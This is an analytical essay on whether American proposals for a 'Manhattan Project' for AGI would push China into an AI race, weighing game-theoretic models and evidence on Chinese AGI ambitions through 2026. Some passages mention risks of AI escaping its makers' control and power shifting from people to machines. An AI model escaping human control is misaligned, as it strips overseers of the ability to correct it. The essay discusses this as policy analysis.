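Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, spent a two-week trip to China asking people how the country would react to an American program, which documents could not show. He found plenty of competence but little funding or will for a race to AGI. Most people did not know what might change that. One suggestion was that a high-profile AI project led by the American government would change it fastest, especially if its explicit goal was American dominance. Todd concluded that calls for a Manhattan Project could easily be self-defeating, and that a country trying to keep its lead should say nothing and hope the situation lasts. He thought that if Washington went ahead anyway, it would need much stricter export restrictions.

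Todd's notes directly support the objection, but only with one suggestion from an informal conversation. That suggestion was also about an actual state project, which is a much bigger step than a recommendation from an advisory panel.

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, replied to Lovely with a second traveler's account, from the physicist Steve Hsu, who had met investors, officials and researchers in Beijing and Shanghai. According to Gwern's summary, which Obsolete reprints in full, Chinese science avoids daring leaps but does world-class follow-up work once the government sets a clear target. Nobody would spend a billion dollars on a single training run without enthusiastic approval from the top leaders, who were more worried about chips, Taiwan and demographics. China could let the Americans go first and then sell the results more cheaply, as the carmaker BYD has done to Tesla. Hsu had long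 predicted that Chinese science would overtake the West's, so he had no obvious reason to play down its ambitions.

If this is right, an American crash program could give China a clear target and give Xi Jinping a reason to order a Chinese program, both of which had been missing.

A commenter in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower* thinks Gwern's summary lost some of Hsu's meaning. In the podcast transcript, Hsu describes a "quiet confidence" that nothing the United States does can stop China's rise, and that China will get its AI training done. Gwern took the phrase to mean apathy. If China is confident rather than apathetic, it might already be working on AI and might not need an American speech to prompt it.

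### What follows a win

Gwern accepted that the United States would probably win a race that it started, since nobody else was racing, but he asked what would happen next. In his scenario, America shows off its AGI with a lead of a year or two. Xi realizes his mistake and declares a national emergency, and China starts its own race knowing that AGI is possible and much of how to build it. Washington then has a year in which it could try to sabotage Chinese AI programs by hacking, bomb them, buy China off with a license, or enjoy rapid economic growth until the Chinese AGIs arrive. Gwern doubted that any government would carry out the violent options, and the others would let China catch up.

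An advocate of racing could answer that a year is a long time in a fast takeoff. If AI can do a decade's research in a year, as Aschenbrenner expected, the winner might have superintelligence before the follower had AGI, and the superintelligence might find a safe way to keep the lead. Gwern had anticipated this answer. He did not think "ask the AGIs" was a plan, because they might only suggest things the government had already refused to do. He compared this to the early Cold War proposal to attack Moscow with nuclear weapons, which could in theory have preserved the American monopoly but was never going to happen. In a later version, *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, he asked supporters of a race why they were so sure that a future government would follow their particular plan.

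Rendall and colleagues have similar doubts about Aschenbrenner's idea of using part of a lead to work on safety. For it to work, China would have to refrain from attacking while the United States finished, and the United States would then have to intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable consequences. The United States would also have to want a safety agreement, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

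Gwern's question is hardest to answer if takeoff is slow. If takeoff is fast, a year's lead might be decisive, but China then has far more reason to fear that lead.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman built their argument on that fear. They accept the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence and try to show that those assumptions make racing a mistake. Their argument has six steps:

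1. Racing makes sense only if the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and states know this.
2. A nuclear-armed rival that knows this has reason to attack the project, or steal from it, before it succeeds.
3. AI would have to improve extremely fast to give such an advantage, and that is when its makers are most likely to lose control of it.
4. Anyone who controls an AI that can overpower foreign militaries could also overpower their own country's institutions.
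5. Even the leading state would therefore do better if both sides held back.
6. Each side can check well enough that the other is holding back.

Therefore, states that accept the case for racing should agree not to race.

Katzke and Futerman support the second step by describing a security dilemma. If China can steal American research, it keeps pace and the United States gains little. If security is too tight for theft, China may turn to force, and a project concentrated in a few guarded sites is easier to destroy. They add that the project's advocates have given China and Russia clear grounds for alarm. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

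Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a rival would attack. Leaders may treat superintelligence as science fiction until they see it, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another's data centers over work that looks harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way.

The third and fourth steps would be reasons not to build superintelligence quickly even if there were no rival. Aschenbrenner would accept much of the third step and say this is why America needs a long lead.

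The fifth step depends on how bad it is to be the only state holding back. In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table matches their text only if the column player's payoff is listed first.) Let *p* again be the chance that the other side holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is above about 11%. This is why they think inspections could be far from perfect and still work.

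The threshold is so low because they regard a race as nearly as bad for everyone as being left behind. Someone who thinks Chinese domination would be much worse might replace the 0 with −20. Holding back would then be better only if *p* were above 72%.

They also give an example of a state that would build superintelligence despite the danger. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of the system if it builds it. If it doesn't, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad as losing control. The United States therefore builds the system because that seems less risky.

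The example leaves out any effect of the American decision on China. To include one, let *q* be the chance that China races if America does, and suppose China wins a quarter of those races. The chance of a bad outcome if America races is then *q*/4 + (1 − *q*/4) × 10%. If *q* stays at 20%, that chance is 14.5%, and racing is still safer than holding back. If American racing raises *q* to 60%, the chance is 23.5%, and holding back is safer. The two choices are equally risky when *q* is about 44%.

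The sixth step looks the weakest. Katzke and Futerman report that arms control is rare, largely because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating also expose military secrets. They expect superintelligence to be an exception, since a project to build it would need enormous data centers that outsiders could see and distinguish from those used for most civilian AI. But companies already train commercial models in the largest data centers, and a photograph of a building does not show what is being trained inside. They acknowledge that more efficient methods, or training spread over many sites, would make an agreement harder to verify.

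### When racing changes the rival's choice

Two of Rendall's co-authors, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argued in 2025 that racing was in nobody's interest, not even the likely winner's. In *Against racing to AGI*, they begin with the prisoner's dilemma they think advocates of racing have in mind, then change the payoffs twice.

| What a state gets if | Advocates' view | Counting the risks of a race | Doubting a decisive advantage |
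|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither side races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both sides race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first change reflects several dangers, including AI that escapes control, preventive war, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Technical work on making AI obey its designers would address only some of these. Much of that work is also useful only if someone can stop development when a problem is found, and a race makes stopping harder. The second change reflects doubts that a leader could get far enough ahead to dominate, because catching up may be easier than pushing forward and rivals can use theft or sabotage.

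Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true in the strict sense, but only just. In the last column, if the rival holds back, a state gets 3 whether it races or not. If the rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So if its choice had no effect on the rival, even a slight doubt about the rival would be enough reason to race. (They ask readers to look only at the order of the payoffs, but the order alone gives this result.)

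The case for restraint therefore depends on the rival reacting to what the state does. If there is a 70% chance that the rival holds back when the state does, holding back is worth 2.1. If racing cuts that chance to 30%, racing is worth 1.6, and the state should hold back. If racing cuts it only to 60%, racing is worth 2.2, and the state should race.

They do argue that the rival will react. Seeing one state race may convince the other that it must race too, or that mutual restraint is impossible. A state that isn't racing can also still use diplomacy and deterrence. They take no position on what a state should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless, because they don't think anyone could be certain of that.

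Their 2026 paper with Rendall proposes a step that doesn't need an agreement. A state could share its research on keeping AI under control, as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, and the state sharing its research would also signal that it would rather not race.

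### Warnings from supporters of American leadership

Some critics of the Manhattan Project idea were not asking for restraint. In the 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy", Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, warned against an American bid for exclusive control of superintelligence. According to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*, they thought it could provoke fierce retaliation from China, possibly a cyberattack. They were predicting hostility, not necessarily a race. Their prediction would hold even if China sabotaged the American project without starting a crash program of its own.

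Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, wanted a huge national AGI program but thought the Manhattan Project was the wrong model. Chessen is a former diplomat, and Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. They expected AGI to be useful in countless fields, so a secret military project with a single purpose would miss most of AGI's value. They thought such a project would also reduce public trust, as the association with bombs had in their view done for nuclear power, and might start a militarized race that the United States could lose. They preferred an open, civilian effort like the Apollo program, which would spread AI through the economy, pay for safety research and include careful diplomacy with China.

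Modeling the program on Apollo instead of the Manhattan Project might reassure Beijing less than its proponents hope. Apollo was a race against the Soviet Union, and they present their program as a way to achieve American dominance in AI. An open civilian program might still make China less afraid of a military surprise, but it would be just as clear a sign to China that AGI was worth having.

### Who promotes the race

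The story of a race with China is also useful to the companies that tell it. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim traced its history in a 2026 paper, looking at how technology firms used it to seek looser regulation, military contracts and export controls. They found it in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and testimony to Congress. The article in Transformer that draws on their work gives these examples, among others:

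- In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook testified to the Senate after a scandal over users' data. He warned that restricting technology such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones.
- Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale won one worth $249 million in 2022.
- The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War".
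- Shortly after publishing his essays, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers. It reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* similarly calls the arms-race framing "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it brings them government patronage. Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story that China is racing to build superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

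The examples show that companies had a motive, but people can profit from saying something true. It is hard to know which contracts the Pentagon would have signed anyway. The companies' interests also differ, since controls that keep chips from China reduce chipmakers' sales. Schmidt chaired a commission that in 2021 called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, and Wang bought that advertisement, yet both later signed the warning against a Manhattan Project. The Transformer article acknowledges that some advocates sincerely believe in the race. It also discloses that Transformer's main funder, Open Philanthropy, funded two of the think tanks the article lists as shaping the Biden administration's policy.

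### Testing the objection

A declaration would cause a Chinese crash program only if four things were true: China was indifferent beforehand, it noticed and believed the declaration, it responded by racing and was able to, and it would not have started anyway. If someone thinks these are 80%, 50%, 50% and 60% likely, each assuming the earlier ones are true, the combined probability is 12%. A person can therefore think every step is at least as likely as not and still expect a declaration not to cause a crash program, although a 12% chance of starting a race between nuclear powers is not small.

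#### China was indifferent

Most of the critics' evidence is about whether China was racing in November 2024. *Against racing to AGI* lists signs that nobody was: governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open-weight, meaning anyone could download them.

A defender of the commission could reply that a secret program would leave little public evidence, and that the critics' test for racing is very strict. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count a state as racing only if the goal of reaching AGI first is the main driver of its AI policy. By that test, the United States might not be racing either. Rendall and colleagues point out that it repeatedly loosened its controls on chip sales to China, even allowing sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 with conditions.

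China could fail the test and still be a formidable competitor. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that those lessons concern talent and steady research funding. A country could invest in both for decades without aiming at AGI, and it would be well placed if it later decided to pursue it.

#### Beijing noticed and believed it

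The commission's report was public, so Chinese officials almost certainly saw it, but they had reason to doubt it. An American China specialist told Transformer that it was an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to anything would get it done. Officials in Beijing can work this out too, and might dismiss talk of a race as a way of selling software to the Pentagon. The United States was also selling China better chips, which could make them doubt that it was racing against them.

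Money from Congress would be harder to dismiss because it would be a costly signal, an act whose expense or risk makes its message believable. Researchers could test this part of the objection by comparing how Chinese officials discussed American proposals before and after the proposals received funding.

#### It raced, and was able to

China's capacity to race depends partly on electricity and chips. Chessen and Martell report that China planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was adding five times as much power generation each year as the United States. They think it could make up for export controls by using many older chips and getting more out of each one. Todd's advice to tighten the controls rests on the assumption that they work, but Phenomenal World (2025) judges that the Biden administration's restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation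 as to have contained it.

It is harder to say whether China would choose to race. The best reply to the critics is that China might follow the strategy Gwern described, letting the Americans pay for the discoveries and catching up a few years later. An expensive American sprint would then be a reason to wait. But waiting makes sense only if China can tolerate coming second, and a declaration that promises American dominance gives it reason to think it can't.

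China could also respond without building anything. It might rely on spies, which would be easy if *America's Superintelligence Project* is right about how badly American laboratories are compromised. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which tougher American technology controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. That danger comes from American actions against Chinese companies, regardless of what Washington says about AGI.

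#### It would not have started anyway

The most serious challenge to the objection is that China didn't need calls for a Manhattan Project to alert it to American progress, which it could already follow through products, research papers and spending on chips. The openness that critics cite as evidence against a race makes that progress easier to follow.

The United States had also already taken a stronger step than publishing a report. In October 2022 it restricted China's access to advanced chips, partly, according to Transformer, because of concern about AGI. If China had still not started a crash program two years later, it may be hard to provoke. Or it may have seen the restrictions as part of a wider struggle over technology and drawn no conclusion about AGI.

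Even in Gwern's story, China starts racing as soon as the Americans demonstrate AGI, so not declaring a program can only delay its start. That delay may still be useful. Suppose China would need five years to build AGI once it decided to, and American companies would take five years without a national program or four with one. If a declaration prompts China to start at once, it finishes one year behind the United States. If there is no declaration or program, and a new American product prompts China to start in the third year, it finishes in the eighth, three years behind. The declared program therefore shortens the American lead by two years, even though China races in both cases.

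On these assumptions, a declared program lengthens the American lead only if it speeds up the United States by more than it brings forward China's start. If a product would have prompted China to start after six months anyway, the same program would add six months to the lead. A country that starts later can also copy more, which would shorten China's five-year timeline and reduce the benefit of keeping the program quiet.

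Nobody can observe when China would have started without a declaration, so the closest evidence is how seriously its leaders were taking AGI before the commission reported.

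## What Chinese leaders believed about AGI, 2017 to early 2025

The critics' case depends on the claim that China was able to race to AGI in November 2024 but wasn't trying to. Outsiders can't know what Chinese leaders privately thought, so both sides argue from what those leaders said, planned, paid for and built.

### What would count as evidence

A government can boast of weapons it doesn't have, as Khrushchev did with missiles, or it can hide a real crash program. Good evidence of racing must therefore be hard to fake and hard to hide. This table orders the evidence from easiest to hardest to fake.

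| Evidence | Could a state that isn't racing produce it? | Could a racing state hide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' speeches | Yes, at no cost | Yes, by talking only about factories and hospitals |
| Published plans | Yes, though officials may then act on them | Partly, but many officials need instructions |
| Announced money | Yes, by relabeling old budgets | Partly, in classified budgets |
| Secrecy about research | Yes, but its scientists and companies lose by it | Not easily, because outsiders notice when scientists stop publishing |
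| Central allocation of computing power | Only by taking chips from companies that want them | Not easily, because companies would notice the missing chips |

The order is debatable in the middle, but a speech clearly shouldn't count for as much as a hundred thousand chips in one place.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in September 2025 that China had championed open-source AI at home and abroad, although often with censorship of political topics. This was close to the opposite of the secrecy expected from a racing state. A government that thought the first country with AGI would dominate the rest would have had good reason to stop its best laboratories from giving their models away. Even in October 2026, Rendall and colleagues did not see secrecy and technology controls like those of the nuclear arms race.

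### One term, two translations

Much of the argument about Chinese speeches and plans concerns the term 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), literally "general artificial intelligence". In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the Politburo, a body of the Communist Party's top leaders, stressed the need to develop it. The term can be translated as AGI or as "general-purpose AI", which could describe a chatbot that handles many tasks without matching people at most of them.

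William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese technology at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), see no real ambiguity in the Chinese term for AGI. They told Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat that the researcher Pei Wang proposed it for the same concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel popularized in English as AGI. Hannas and Chang's team has studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and finds that writers use the two terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese.

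ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, published in April 2025, presents the argument for the more modest translation. It is a debate between two invented characters, a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic. The Skeptic points out that party newspapers usually explain what a major announcement means. A couple of months after the Politburo meeting, a *People's Daily* article did this by contrasting general-purpose AI with specialized AI. It described general-purpose AI as systems that can do several kinds of task, not ones that outthink people, and said even these were at an early stage.

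The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then used the same term for one focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects the ministry described aimed to set up data centers with just 1,024 AI chips by 2025.

Hannas and Chang are probably right about how Chinese writers generally use the term, but the ministry's officials had strong career reasons to read the Politburo correctly. If they had thought it wanted machines as capable as people within a few years, they would hardly have settled for a thousand chips. The English term is not very precise either. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that jokes about being "all about bubbles", and concludes that in this setting AGI is just a business buzzword.

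Analysts also disagree about the 2017 national AI plan. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023) reads the plan as saying that China intends to build "broadly capable artificial intelligence", which it treats as another name for AGI. ChinaTalk's Skeptic says top leaders first used the Chinese term for AGI in 2023 and that Beijing's priorities around 2017 were facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and industrial automation. The government spent about $300 million on an AI "megaproject" from that period, which ended up funding dozens of small research projects. That is little more than 1% of the Manhattan Project's cost in 2008 dollars.

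If "AGI" is the right translation, Chinese leaders had adopted the goal about a year and a half before the commission recommended it to Congress, so they could hardly have got the idea from the commission. If they only meant something like a better ChatGPT, they may have learned something new from the report about how much Americans valued AI.

But even the stronger translation implies nothing about takeoff. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) defines general AI only by how its skills compare with people's, which leaves open how soon it might arrive and how much a lead would matter.

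### The case that China was not racing

ChinaTalk examined whether China was "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AI able to surpass people in essentially every kind of thinking is likely within years rather than decades, which would justify investing heavily in it. It concluded that the skeptical case was stronger, especially about the government. It found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon, and no central push to build it.

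The Skeptic quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the party's Central Science and Technology Commission, as saying that China "will not blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". The Believer dismisses this as diplomacy meant to calm the Americans. That may be right, and because Ding could easily have said this even if China were racing, the statement is weak evidence by itself. It is useful mainly because it fits with stronger evidence, particularly about chips.

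China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, according to an estimate the Skeptic cites. That was enough for ten clusters of 100,000, the size American companies were building, but the chips were scattered among small clusters, many of them partly idle. The Believer blames American export controls for the lack of large clusters. The controls did slow China's access to the best chips, but scarcity is a reason to pool chips. A government that thought AGI was near could have ordered companies to do so, and there is no public sign that Beijing did.

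There was also a large funding gap. These are ChinaTalk's figures:

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in a leading AI start-up | $1 billion from Alibaba in Moonshot AI | $14 billion from Microsoft in OpenAI |
| Value of leading AI start-ups | At most $3.3 billion, apart from DeepSeek at perhaps $1–10 billion | $300 billion for OpenAI, $61.5 billion for Anthropic |
| Large announced program | $28 billion a year from the Bank of China for five years | $100 billion a year intended for Stargate, a data-center venture |
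| One company's spending | $17.5 billion a year planned by Alibaba for cloud and AI infrastructure | $77.8 billion by Amazon in 2024 |

The gap is better evidence about investors than about the state, because most of the American money was private. By this measure, Washington was not running a crash program either. The Bank of China's plan is the most relevant entry because the bank is state-owned and its chairman called large AI models "a strategic pillar for ensuring national security". But the money was also for robotics, biomanufacturing, new materials and low-altitude aircraft, whereas a crash program has a single goal. The Believer replies that the chairman named computing centers as a priority, so a good part of the money might still go to large-scale computing.

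Regulation is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Baidu had a demonstration version of its chatbot in March 2023, but had to wait months for regulators to finish their rules and license it before a general release. The delay shows that Beijing was willing to slow products down to keep political control. We can infer little about research from it, because it affected the chatbot's public release and not the training of new models.

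Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found that most influential government advisers saw today's methods as a promising step toward AGI but probably not enough to reach it. They weren't sure that China's top leaders considered AGI desirable, since those leaders had not made it a national target. Beijing wanted AI to help move the economy away from cheap exports. American Affairs suggests that Beijing may sincerely measure success differently, so Americans are wrong to see this focus on applications as settling for second best.

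Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper "The Most Dangerous Fiction" takes this argument furthest. In passages quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he says that a race "needs at least two competitors trying to win". He thinks it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely, but he objects that China's own discussion of AI did not frame the competition this way.

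He also considers the mismatch dangerous. If some officials think they are competing for permanent dominance while others see an important but normal technology, they will struggle to make stable agreements or deter one another. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if decision-makers had held very different views of what the bombs could do.

### The case that it was

By contrast, CSET's analysts concluded in their 2023 study, after years of reading Chinese sources, that China's claims to be working toward AGI were genuine. Their lead analyst, Hannas, was previously the CIA's senior expert on open-source analysis of China. The researchers examined Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022. Most described routine applications, but a significant number dealt with technologies that could lead to AGI.

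Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025), in *Wuhan’s AI Development*, go further and say that China and the United States are in a race to AGI. They describe two state-backed efforts in the inland city of Wuhan:

- In May 2021, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the technology company Huawei and a local development zone announced a platform for "autonomously controllable AGI". Its immediate purpose was to bring AI into the city's factories, laboratories and businesses.
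- In November 2022, a group led by Peking University opened an institute in the same zone to build a "large-scale social simulator". This is a virtual society of millions of people in which officials could try out policies and watch for trouble.

Zhu Songchun, chief scientist of the Peking University group's institute, is a former professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who also founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. He thinks genuine AGI requires "embodiment", meaning the AI learns by acting in a real or simulated environment instead of from internet text. In January 2025, China's main science-funding agency included such simulations in a guide to AGI research. Hannas and colleagues take this as confirmation of state support, and they expect Beijing to extend the Wuhan project to the rest of the country if it succeeds.

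This evidence shows a weakness in the Skeptic's case. Counting chips only tests whether China is racing in the American way. China's state researchers might never build a cluster of 100,000 chips if they expect to reach AGI by other routes, including brain science. Hannas and colleagues cite DeepSeek, whose success with far less computing power surprised Americans in January 2025, as a reminder that such routes may exist.

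The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research institute, says that Beijing's city government and other local governments had included AGI in their initiatives since 2020, and that the party sees frontier research and the spread of AI through the economy as supporting each other. If so, the Skeptic is wrong to treat China's interest in using AI in factories and hospitals as evidence that it didn't care about AGI.

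The Wuhan project still doesn't look much like a crash program. The Academy's institute there planned a team of 200 researchers. The city's main AI computing center had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024, roughly equal to 400 of Nvidia's H100 chips if the figure uses the usual precision for AI training. Embodied AI might need less computing power than large language models, though, so limited computing power doesn't prove that the project's goals were modest. The project's backers also publicized their work in press releases and at public forums, and planned to try it out in one city, then one province, then the whole country.

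The developers do expect a kind of self-improvement, in which the AI gets better by serving the city and can then serve it better. But an AI that learns from factories and crowds has to wait for events in the physical world, so the plan is closer to a slow takeoff. The developers also mainly promised better industry and tighter social control, not military dominance. This reading fits CSET's other work. According to a December 2025 report on CSET's site, China is pursuing embodied AI both for commercial reasons and as a path to AGI.

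CSET and Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore disagree less than their language suggests. CSET has good evidence that Chinese institutions were trying to build AGI, so Americans did not invent that ambition. But Ó hÉigeartaigh claims that Americans invented the idea of a Chinese race for lasting dominance, and little in the Wuhan study contradicts this.

### Companies and the state

The clearest Chinese statements about AGI come from companies. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, said, "Our destination is AGI." The head of Moonshot AI called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu AI, talked about research on superintelligence and "superalignment", the problem of keeping a superintelligence under control. Other executives were less convinced. Baidu's Robin Li said the best current systems were far from AGI and that nobody yet knew how to get there.

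A Chinese leader could want AGI without wanting a decisive advantage. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, defined AGI as able to perform more than 80% of human capabilities. He reasoned that wages make up half of the world's GDP, so AGI would create the world's largest industry. That is a reason to invest heavily, but a company can still do very well by coming second in a market that large.

The public evidence about who believed what looks roughly like this:

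| | Wanted AGI | Expected it soon | Expected a fast, decisive takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top leaders | Perhaps, depending on the translation | No clear evidence | No clear evidence |
| Policy advisers | Some did | Mostly not | Little evidence |
| State institutes | Several did | Unclear | Little evidence, and the Wuhan plan was gradual |
| AI start-ups | Many did | Some probably did | Unclear, though Zhipu studied superintelligence |
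| Alibaba | Yes, by early 2025 | Unclear | It described a market |

The strongest counterexample among people close to the state comes from Gao Wen, the head of Pengcheng Lab, who once briefed Xi Jinping on AI. In February 2025, he wrote in the *People's Daily* that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI, and called AI the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". This comes close to the commission's view, although he didn't say how fast the change would be or whether a lead would last.

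ChinaTalk's Believer adds that some Chinese thinkers worry about AGI causing human extinction, which would make no sense if they thought AGI was fantasy. That is a fair point about those thinkers, but their fear is also a reason to stay out of a race. There is also no evidence that the people who set the budget shared that fear.

On this evidence, China was probably an indifferent rival in November 2024, in the sense that matters to the critics. Its government wanted to lead in AI and tolerated or funded people who wanted AGI, but it did not act as if a fast takeoff was near. It more likely doubted that AGI was a prize worth racing for than felt safe, because American chip restrictions had already given it reason for fear. If so, an American declaration of a Manhattan Project for AGI would do most of its harm by strengthening Beijing's belief in that prize.

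### What public sources can't show

Public documents don't show what the Politburo discussed in private, what the army funded, or whether Xi took AGI more seriously than his ministries did. Hannas collected Chinese government funding plans for 2024 and 2025, but The Washington Times (2025) reports that it is difficult to determine exactly how much China spends on alternative routes to AGI, such as the kind of research done in Wuhan.

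Finding no sign of a crash program is stronger evidence against one if such a program would be hard to hide. Suppose an analyst initially puts the chance that China has a secret program at 30%. If such a program would leave public traces 80% of the time, finding none should lower the estimate to about 8%. If it would leave traces only 40% of the time, the estimate should fall to about 20%. A program that used a huge cluster of chips would probably be closer to the 80% case, and a small institute with an unusual method closer to the 40% case. A leader's private belief might leave no trace until he acted on it.

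The timing of the evidence also makes it hard to interpret. The Bank of China's program, Gao's article and the science agency's guide all appeared in January or February 2025, after the commission's November 2024 report. They may reflect views that Chinese officials had held for years, or a reaction to events after the report, including DeepSeek's success. Earlier evidence is a safer guide to China's position before the report, but there is less of it, and most of it is about AI in general rather than AGI.

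ChinaTalk warned that its verdict could soon be out of date. It said to watch for the government or major investors starting to centralize resources radically while changing their public tone.

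## What Washington said and what Beijing did, January 2025 to August 2026

Between January 2025 and August 2026, American officials talked constantly about an AI race and several times about a new Manhattan Project. If such talk can make an indifferent rival start racing, China should have shown signs of doing so in those 20 months.

The test is rough because China took about a dozen notable steps in AI during this period. If their timing had been random, at least one would have come within three months of any given American speech more than 80% of the time. So a Chinese step that follows an American one proves very little. It means more if the step was new, if the officials behind it cited the American one, or if only a state that wanted to reach AGI first would have taken it.

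Three other causes were at work. American chip controls should push China to make its own chips and get more out of the ones it has. The success of the Chinese start-up DeepSeek should lead officials to court its founder and support open models. Visible American progress should change what Chinese laboratories aim for, whatever politicians in Washington say. If American rhetoric had persuaded Beijing to race, official goals should have changed soon after a declaration, along with more central control of computing power and more secrecy.

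### Stargate and DeepSeek

On January 21, 2025, the day after his inauguration, President Trump appeared with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to present Stargate, a new company that would build data centers for OpenAI. In OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the partners said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years. They promised to "secure American leadership in AI", help protect the country's security, and take a critical step on the path to AGI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the "most important project of this era" (Goldman, 2025).

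An investment of $500 billion over four years averages $125 billion a year, about the same share of today's American economy as the Manhattan Project took in its peak year. But the initial funders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the Emirati investor MGX. The government only hosted the announcement and praised the plan, and the stated intention to invest was not binding.

Beijing could still learn something from it. Levin and Maas had suggested watching for laboratories that suddenly seek far more money, because such laboratories have probably found a way to use it. That lesson came from how much investors were willing to risk, so it would have been much the same if Trump had stayed away.

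China's leaders were already paying attention to AI companies. On January 20, the day before the Stargate announcement, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivaled the best OpenAI had made publicly available. That day its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting in Beijing with Premier Li Qiang about the government's plans for the year. Four weeks later Xi Jinping met a group of leading entrepreneurs that included Liang.

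Li's meeting can't have been a response to Stargate. Xi's meeting could have been, but DeepSeek had just embarrassed the American industry, which was reason enough to invite its founder. The guests also included makers of cars, phones and batteries, so Xi was probably trying to encourage private business in general.

The more important change was that the Chinese state owned part of DeepSeek by July 2026, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of observations from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. They write that DeepSeek has no conventional business model, and that its value depends on its fame as a national champion and on the expectation that the state will support it. Buying into a laboratory whose declared goal is AGI makes the state look a little more like a participant in a race to build it.

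But there are explanations other than a race to AGI. Central and local governments were seeking shares in Chinese start-ups, and DeepSeek still intended to publish its models for anyone to download, which a state in such a race would be very unlikely to allow.

### The energy secretary's Manhattan Project

On February 28, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright visited Oak Ridge, Tennessee, one of the sites of the original Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025) quotes him as saying, "We're at the start of a new Manhattan Project." In the same release, a Tennessee congressman looked forward to winning "the AI Arms Race". Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* reports that Wright called for a "Manhattan Project 2".

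The occasion was a "1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session", to which OpenAI and nine national laboratories had invited more than 1,000 scientists to spend a day trying leading AI models on research problems and judging the answers. Wright announced no program or budget for his new Manhattan Project. In July he wrote on social media that "The AI race is the second Manhattan project", according to The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary*. He was thus applying the phrase to what American companies were already doing.

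China took no step in the next few months that looks like a response to Wright, as the theory of cheap talk would predict. Chinese officials could see that Wright had a reason to compare AI to the atomic bomb, because he wanted more power plants, and that the comparison had led only to a day of testing chatbots.

### "Winning the Race", AI+ and Alibaba

The administration published its main statement of policy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025), on July 23, 2025. In the preface, Trump called it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, describes the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

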